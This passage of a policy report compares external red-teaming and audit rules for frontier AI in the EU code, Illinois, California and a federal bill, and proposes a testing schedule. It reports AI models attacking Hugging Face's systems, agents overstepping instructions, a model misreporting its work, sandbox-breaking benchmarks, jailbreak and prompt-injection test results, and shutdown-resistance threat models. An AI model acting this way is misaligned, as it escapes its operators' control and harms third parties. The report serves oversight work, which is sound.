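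Developers must not retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as closing their accounts. This protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

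This is one of the chapter's stronger provisions because it limits the developer's control over unfavorable findings. But it protects only independent external evaluators, and a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account may not qualify as one. It also wouldn't clearly have covered Cathedral, which broke into Anthropic's business systems instead of evaluating a model.

### Security reviews of the developer itself

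Appendix 4.5 covers attacks on the company, such as attempts to steal a model's weights. It calls for "frequent" red-teaming of networks and physical access, bug bounties for public-facing systems, and tests of staff integrity. It requires regular reviews by an outside security firm only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. The appendix sets no interval for any of these measures, so a frontier developer could comply with less outside testing than DORA requires of a large bank.

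The condition about expertise is a weak point. The duty applies only once a company decides that its own security staff aren't good enough, and few companies will want to put that in writing. Cathedral got in even though Anthropic presumably has capable security staff.

The chapter specifies the attackers a developer must plan for, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A developer could base the size and length of its security tests on this description, although the appendix doesn't require it to.

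### The choices left to developers

Many of the chapter's exact numbers concern paperwork, though the six-month rule is the main exception. A developer has five business days to send the AI Office an updated report, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The chapter usually uses the words "appropriate" and "adequate" for the length of a test, the depth of access and the number of outside evaluators.

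The words "appropriate" and "adequate" place some limits on what developers can choose. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and the preamble adds that this will often mean at least state-of-the-art methods. The code doesn't define "adequate", so the AI Office can tell a developer that ten days wasn't adequate, but it would have to argue the point case by case.

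There is a good argument for this flexibility. OpenAI released its always-on agents 14 months after the code's publication, and a fixed list of tests from July 2025 might well have missed their risks. The right method also depends on the risk. A cyber test can be largely automated, but a test of manipulation may need human volunteers. Samwald and colleagues want developers to use better methods as they appear, which a detailed rulebook could discourage.

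However, vague terms make results hard to compare. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* for requirements clear enough that a regulator in one country can interpret an evaluator's results from another. CSET regards the chapter as a possible guide to global expectations, so other governments may copy its gaps as well as its rules. Flexibility seems easier to defend for methods than for time and access. A minimum of 20 business days, with a written reason for any shorter period, would give evaluators time to run their tests and still let them invent new ones.

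### How signatories are applying the code

There is little public evidence, partly because developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety practices align with the code, but readers can't tell from a company's own account whether it applied the exemptions fairly. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it.

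Much of the interpretation of the code seems to happen in private. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Commission was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes, according to Arab48. On 17 July, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office discussed monitoring models after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office thinks data on how people use a model can feed into the risk assessment. The AI Office also told signatories that they could relax their standards in response to a competitor's equally risky release only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

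The next workshop, in January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, who get the kind of inside access that METR had at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, asks whether such evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, what extra qualifications the evaluators need, and who should grade them.

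## What US state laws and federal proposals require

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. No other US state has this requirement. The auditor must check whether the developer followed the law and its own published safety rules, but the law does not require anyone to red-team a model.

The other state laws on frontier AI require less. California and New York make developers publish information about their testing but don't set a minimum amount of testing. California has also written rules for AI auditors, though no developer has to hire one. Several proposals go further, but none had become law by early December 2026.

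| Law or proposal | Status | Outside compliance audit | Outside adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in January 2028 | Every year for large developers | Not required |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Not required, but auditors must follow rules | Not required |
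| California's November recommendations | Proposal only | Continuing checks by licensed organisations | "Independent safety testing", not yet defined |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In committee | Every year for large developers | Left to the licensed organisations that assess the very largest developers |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The state House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the law, applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after January 2028 has 90 days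 before the duty begins.

Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. On the wording alone, a developer could meet this requirement by describing a thorough programme of external red-teaming or by explaining that it seldom uses outsiders. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, and it could comply by stating that none were.

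The law does require developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes the promises in them binding. Suppose the law had been in force in 2026 and OpenAI's framework had promised an outside jailbreak test before every new model, but not before updates. An auditor would have found the test done before GPT-5.6 launched in July and recorded no deviation for the August update. If the framework had promised a test before updates too, skipping it would have been a deviation, but the auditor might not have reported it until months later, when customers had already moved to GPT-6.

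A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently drop a commitment to outside testing and release a model weeks before telling the public about the change.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for companies of this size, so the embarrassment of a published deviation may matter more.

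### Who can audit in Illinois, and what they report

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law doesn't require accreditation, a certificate or a minimum number of years of experience. The expertise requirement concerns the firm's hiring history rather than the people who will do the work. An accounting firm that had brought in a few AI safety researchers could plausibly qualify, while a team of excellent jailbreakers with no auditing experience might not. That is reasonable for a compliance audit, but it means that qualifying as an auditor would be little evidence of red-teaming skill.

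The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't bar an auditor from auditing the same developer year after year, and it has no equivalent of FedRAMP's two-year gap between advising a provider and assessing it. Whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest" is unclear.

The auditor's report must cover:

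- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages conflicts

The law requires a developer to hire an auditor annually but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

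State officials also get the redacted copy. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), DLA Piper's guide to the law, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Yet the law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The audit does not test the models, though some descriptions suggest that it does. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists it under "testing requirement", and DLA Piper's headline refers to audits "of AI models". A customer who relied on either could think that someone had tried to break the model.

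### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are very similar to the Illinois law apart from the audit, according to DLA Piper. Developers have to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, but no outsider has to confirm that they did. Neither law sets a testing interval or a standard for testers.

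An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement as one of several changes made to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). In New York, the new oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The department requires banks to do a penetration test every year, but the AI developers it will oversee have no such duty.

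One serious argument for starting with disclosure is the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies ways to check their claims.

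This seems a good reason to keep detailed testing methods out of a statute. It is a weaker reason to leave out independent checks, since unverified disclosures are poor evidence for the next law. The Carnegie report partly supports this view. It calls SB 53 a first step, says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

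### Rules for auditors that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that deal with assessors rather than developers. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the statute itself wouldn't rule out either months of adversarial attacks or a review of documents. The agency can write a stricter rule. It must also have procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such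 as misleading statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have had a state commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with the advanced one covering a system's security and robustness. The law that Newsom signed leaves out that distinction, which would have helped buyers tell an audit from a test.

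SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. As an incentive, it makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq reads this as possible protection for the developer. But the law doesn't specify which side the audit should help, and a report listing problems that the developer then ignored would probably help the person suing. How courts interpret the provision matters to developers in practice, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

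Under AB 1405, nobody can sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from January 2029 without registering, according to Mondaq. To register, auditors must supply details such as their services, procedures and any certifications they hold. They must keep their records for at least ten years, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations as well as its results. They can't evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the independence and reporting rules.

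The law's twelve-month conflict rule applies to individual staff. An audit firm can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. If the head of a developer's jailbreak defences joined an audit firm in March, they couldn't audit those defences until the following March, but a colleague at the firm could start at once. As Mondaq describes it, the rule covers people who arrive from the developer, so it wouldn't exclude an auditor who hopes to work there next.

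A red-teaming firm may have to register if its work counts as a covered audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm hired only to find jailbreaks probably isn't doing that. This is less clear if the client wants to use the results as proof that it followed its SB 53 framework. It would help if the agency clarified this before 2029.

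### California's executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. The order followed several security incidents, including the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and the order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. Sources conflict on the deadline for the auditor register. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 in the same article, while Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives only December. December looks more likely, but auditors can confirm the date in the order itself.

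The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, such as stationing verification organisations inside AI companies and requiring outside checks of their safety documents. Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

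This measure comes closer than any other in the table to requiring an outside test. But a capability evaluation might count as "safety testing", so a bill would have to specify whether evaluators must attack the safeguards, who does the testing and how often.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that one part of California's plan would require companies to have a tested plan for shutting down their models. They would have to red-team ways the shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it, a model copying its weights elsewhere, or an intruder reaching the controls. An independent evaluator would check the shutdown plan, though the developer could apparently carry out the attacks itself.

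The recommendations also address some weaknesses of the Illinois law. According to Wiblin, evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the evaluators, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to developers.

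California's legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has welcomed the report's proposals on standards and independent verification. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits. Wiblin notes two faster routes. An urgency bill needs two-thirds of both houses and takes effect when the governor signs it. A law from a special session needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

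### Audits and licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Its duties depend on the developer's size.

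A commentary by amuse on X, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, describes the tiers. Large developers would publish a framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed it, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation for ongoing assessment. This top tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

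An auditor would check whether the developer did what its framework said, while a verification organisation would assess whether following the framework exactly would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the developer uses the model internally. In the example of OpenAI's August update, an auditor could find nothing wrong because the framework did not commit OpenAI to testing updates, but a verification organisation could object that it should have.

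Answering the second question about a model with dangerous capabilities probably requires attacking its safeguards, or relying on somebody who has. But the bill doesn't prescribe a testing method. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this kind of verification, considers that a strength because competing organisations can improve their methods and the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. The risk is that developers will choose the least demanding organisation, and the government may not discover how weak that organisation's tests were until something goes wrong.

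The Department of Commerce would issue the licences and set the qualifications, through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough assessors, whether new ones can enter the market and how independent they are. Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would expand independent verification.

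As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), but the revised text had not appeared by late November. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both houses, and bills that haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast,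 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

### Federal testing without a statute

AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require them to let outsiders attack their models, and it doesn't replace the Illinois audit.

The federal government also evaluates frontier models under a framework that it hasn't fully published. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as a way of deciding which models companies can release. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the details and received 132 pages of records, which by Marcus's account revealed very little. These evaluations may be more demanding than anything in state law, but a customer or foreign regulator can't use them to judge a model without knowing what the government tested or what counted as a pass.

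### Several rulebooks and few assessors

Technology companies object that states will impose different requirements. At a Washington event on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued for a consistent national approach and warned that conflicting rules fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try out different approaches. He objected to a proposal to override their laws for three years because that is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026).

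State rules for frontier developers don't yet differ much. DLA Piper sees the three disclosure laws as an emerging national standard. The Illinois law lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, if that law or document requires audits that are roughly as strict or stricter. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept reports written for similar requirements where it can. Most smaller businesses fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties.

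Assessors could have more trouble than developers. A security firm that earns 80% of its income from one AI company would probably fail the EU code's independence test. It might pass in Illinois, because having a large customer isn't obviously a "financial interest". SB 813 rules out operational and management dependence but treats financial relationships as conflicts to manage, so whether the firm would qualify in California depends on the criteria its agency writes. A shared definition of independence would be more useful than a shared list of tests, because the list would go out of date much sooner.

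Wiblin, who supports the California plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier developer in depth. The commentary by amuse on X warns of a hypothetical system in which only three firms can inspect, each appointment takes nine months and a rejected developer never learns why. The concern is fair, and the EU code has an exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

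The FRONTIER Act reduces the shortage of qualified assessors by limiting licensed assessment to very few companies, and the GAO's annual reports would show whether the supply of assessors was growing. Neither measure provides training, so a legislature that wants outside tests by 2028 would have to fund it, or at least publish its qualification rules, well before then.

### Paper audits and the case for government review

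A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, so it can miss dangerous model behavior if the framework is inadequate. In covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators got usable attack-planning information from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Their developers could still have passed such an audit if they had followed their frameworks.

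Supporters of audits can argue that few developers would make a false claim about their testing to an auditor who can see the records. An auditor could also catch a developer cutting a planned six-week test to two weeks, but only if the developer's framework promised six weeks. Developers that expect audits therefore have a reason to make their promises vague.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough. Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states that a private firm may not have. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, high-risk systems would undergo testing in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast.

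The main arguments against relying on government alone concern speed, accountability and capacity. A single agency with a backlog could delay every release, and a company that disagreed with it could not turn to another assessor. Officials might also keep their methods secret, as they have with the current federal framework. However, *amuse on X* relays a *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, so Congress should examine closely how much choice the bill gives developers over who assesses them.

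Government testers could test the areas where secrecy matters most, such as nuclear weapons, and leave the rest to licensed firms. UK AISI and private firms both attacked GPT-5.6 before its launch, so the two kinds of testing can run side by side. The law would need to require both kinds of testers to attack the safeguards, because otherwise either could just review the developer's paperwork.

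## Setting a testing schedule for a frontier model

Neither the EU's code of practice nor any US state law gives developers a complete timetable for external red-teaming. Developers usually schedule it around the launch date. Testers get a candidate version a few weeks before release, and the developer publishes a summary of their findings in the system card. A better schedule needs a list of the versions in use, a rule for deciding which changes matter, a set of events that trigger a test, a maximum gap between tests, and a division of work between automated tools and human testers.

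### How developers time outside tests now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during training) and the final launch candidates. This is a good baseline for a testing schedule. The institute also compared eight developers, relying partly on their own answers, and found no mention of outside tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

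| Developer and model | Longest outside access before release | Version tested | Outside tests finished before wide internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Preview version | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | The released version | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early snapshots | Not stated |
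| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Testing an early version gives the developer more time to fix what the testers find, but the testers may never attack the version customers get. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the outside testers' first findings and compared them with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. That was a reasonable way to address the problem, but it left Anthropic to judge which findings applied to the final version.

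The timing in 2026 looks similar. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and Claude Fable 5.1 both cite outside testing by METR on how far the model could automate AI research. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again hired four private red-teaming firms, and UK AISI ran short of time to finish its part of the testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch on 3 September, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

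On 28 September, UK AISI published a study in which Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol had, according to an AFP report carried by the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên (*OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*). The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so both results could be right. But customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks before the institute published its less favourable result.

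CAISI worked in a different order in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the agency had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how it was built, then red-teamed the released product. The attack it developed worked about half the time. Testing after release guarantees that the testers have the right version, but customers are exposed until the testing is done, as with the PCI DSS rule. For a model with dangerous capabilities, it makes more sense to test the frozen final version before release and confirm the main results afterwards.

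When the launch date is fixed, any delay in supplying the model shortens the test, and if the test ends the day before launch, the developer has no time to fix anything. The schedule should instead set a fixed number of testing days, counted from the day the testers have a working final version. Under that rule, the testing period for GPT-5.5 wouldn't have begun when UK AISI received a faulty set-up. Developers can change their launch plans when they want to. Thanh Niên reported that OpenAI decided in September not to release Astra 6.1 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority or report properly on its work.

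### Listing the versions in use

Within a month of its launch, GPT-6 Astra was deployed in several configurations that would give different results under attack. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more. Vetted security teams can get "Daybreak Blue" access, under which Astra refuses much less, and its completion rate on one set of exploit-writing tasks rises from 2.4% to 92%. A jailbreak test of the ordinary version would reveal little about what a criminal could do with a stolen Daybreak account. The system that monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour also doesn't cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces.

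Related models also need their own entries in the schedule. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the same types of data as Astra, and tested all three against the same jailbreaks with the production filters off. On prompts about severe biological misuse, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. A customer who chose Luna for its price and relied on Astra's test results would overestimate how often the model itself refuses these prompts.

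For each entry, the developer should record:

- the exact version of the model and of its safeguards
- the tools it can use and the data it can reach
- who has access, including the developer's own staff
- the date of the last outside test and the exact version the testers attacked

The testing schedule should include internal versions because the danger can begin before launch, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. That would be a good point to bring in outside testers. In 2025, outside testers were still finishing their work on GPT-5 when OpenAI's staff were already using it widely.

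A product name does not reliably identify a model version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. An attentive customer could find out about these changes. If a developer updates a model silently, an outsider cannot know that an earlier test result no longer applies.

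To prevent this, the developer can give each combination of model and safeguards a fingerprint, a short code computed from their files, which changes whenever the files change. Testers would put the fingerprint in their report, and the developer would publish the fingerprint of the version in use. Anyone could then check whether the two match without seeing the model.

### Deciding which changes are material

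A material change is one large enough to make earlier test results unreliable. Developers tend to decide for themselves whether a particular update qualifies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Pro. Outsiders can't easily check such decisions against the developers' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found twelve companies' policies so vaguely worded that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

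Anthropic often compares a new model with a more capable one that it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, states that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This is a fair way to limit capability testing, since a weaker model is unlikely to give a criminal more help than a stronger one. It doesn't work for safeguards, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, as GPT-6 Luna is compared with Astra.

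A stricter rule would treat every change to the model, its safeguards, its tools or its users as material unless the developer shows otherwise. To show that a change is not material, the developer would run the same automated attacks on the new version and on the last version that outsiders tested, and compare the results against a limit set in advance.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 attacks, and 20 of them succeed against the old version. If 32 succeed against the new one, the difference may be due to chance, because two equally resistant versions would show a gap that large about 9% of the time. If 40 succeed, that probability falls below 1%. Both calculations treat the two runs as independent. A cautious developer would call for a human test at 32, because a false alarm takes up only a few days of testing, while a missed weakness could remain exploitable until the next release.

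The automated comparison can identify some material changes but may miss others, so new tools or wider access should trigger a human test regardless of the scores.

### Events that call for a test

| Event | Earlier results it can invalidate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All of them, including tests of the systems that contain the model | Full outside test, starting before wide internal use |
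| New tools, types of input or agent features | Prompt injection and misuse of permissions | Targeted outside test before release |
| Changed safeguards, including late fixes | Jailbreaks | Targeted test of the final set-up |
| Fine-tuning access | Refusals, which customers may be able to train away | Test of the customisation service before it opens |
| Wider release | Any result that relied on trusted users | Full test of the safeguards that replace that trust |
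| Incident or near miss | Whatever the earlier test assumed wouldn't happen | Start within days, on similar models too |
| New class of attack | Jailbreaks or prompt injection, even if the system hasn't changed | Automated trial on every listed version within days, then human testers |

A new model can invalidate earlier tests of software that hasn't changed. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, models attack software similar to what the company uses internally, including programs that separate a model from the rest of a network. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22 targets and Astra broke ten. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind that software, but a test showing that the software could contain Sol would have been a poor reason to trust it to contain Astra.

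New agent features can matter as much to a testing schedule as a new model. OpenAI's dots are always-on agents that work through a series of tasks. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Testing on single tasks would probably have missed this increase.

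A model should get a full test before wider release because the new users may be the main danger. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and critical software providers, and it built new safeguards before releasing a similarly powerful model, Fable 5, to everyone. Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme form of wider release. Testing should come first because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's v3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, though DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them.

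Event triggers have the advantage of requiring tests when the risk has changed. But as with PCI DSS, the company decides whether a change calls for a test, and a model that stays on sale unchanged may never trigger one.

### Setting the longest permitted gap

A calendar limit covers that case, and an outsider can check whether it has been met without knowing anything about the model. Its drawback is that the test date doesn't depend on the risk. Under a six-month limit, a developer could go five months without testing after a dangerous change, and would have to test a model that hardly anybody still uses.

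One way to choose the limit is to estimate how often someone discovers a new method that beats the safeguards. If such discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of μ a year, the probability that none has arrived after T years is e^(−μT). For at least an even chance that the old result still holds, the gap can't be longer than:

T = ln 2 / μ

The limit is a little over eight months with one discovery a year, about four months with two, and about two months with four. The EU code's six months would correspond to roughly 1.4 discoveries a year. A developer can estimate its rate by counting how often bug bounties, automated searches and outside researchers find a working method that the last full test missed. The count will be too low if few people are looking.

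AI is probably raising this rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building and expected no model released in 2026 to breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

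That result concerns attacks on networks, so it is most relevant to tests of a developer's own infrastructure. There is less evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that newer automated attackers such as its GPT-Red find more weaknesses with the same computing power, and outsiders will presumably build similar tools. A program that runs continuously could find in a week what took a person months, so a clean test result would stay useful for less time. For a model that could help with serious attacks, six months looks like the longest a developer should allow between tests, and three would be easier to justify.

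### Automated attacks between human tests

Automated programs can test a model continuously, which seems to avoid the argument about intervals. They can attack every new version within hours, repeat an attempt thousands of times, and detect the return of an old weakness before customers encounter it. For Astra, OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new methods. None of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a working exploit, but the search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

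But an automated score can overstate how well safeguards work. Astra refused a set of biological misuse prompts 98.2% of the time, while the same prompts got past GPT-5.6 Sol about 90% of the time. OpenAI points out that it built the prompts to beat its earlier models, so the gap mostly shows that the company has fixed known weaknesses. To test beyond those weaknesses, it took half the prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used in training. Outside testers could go further by running their own set of attacks, which the developer never sees, on each new version.

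The choice of measure also matters. In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would succeed within 15 attempts per scenario. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a figure for repeated attempts is more useful for monitoring risk, because real attackers can usually try again.

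The tests of dots show why human testers are still necessary. OpenAI's attacking program sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails among 50,000 messages, and none succeeded. A version that refined its emails after each failure made 2,638 attempts, also without success. But human red-teamers from inside and outside the company found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for the user's approval. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and retested some of the scenarios.

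In the jailbreak tests of Astra, automated programs found new methods, while the four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. The programs had an advantage, though, because much of the internal work could draw on the model's reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, whereas the firms were told which attempts each layer of safeguards had blocked.

Automated programs should replay old attacks on every version of the model, vary them, and alert people when success rates rise, because this work benefits from repetition. People should test new tools, invent attacks for changed safeguards, build realistic scenarios, and judge whether an answer is dangerous. If the developer runs the automated tests, outside testers should still get the full results, including those from runs the developer stopped early. Otherwise, the developer could call its testing continuous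 without anyone outside knowing what it had found.

### A year with six releases

If a developer releases a new version every two months but pays for only one outside test a year, the result applies to the newest version for at most two months in twelve. Judging by OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company has released versions faster than that, following GPT-6 Sol in late September with GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.2 Sol by the end of November.

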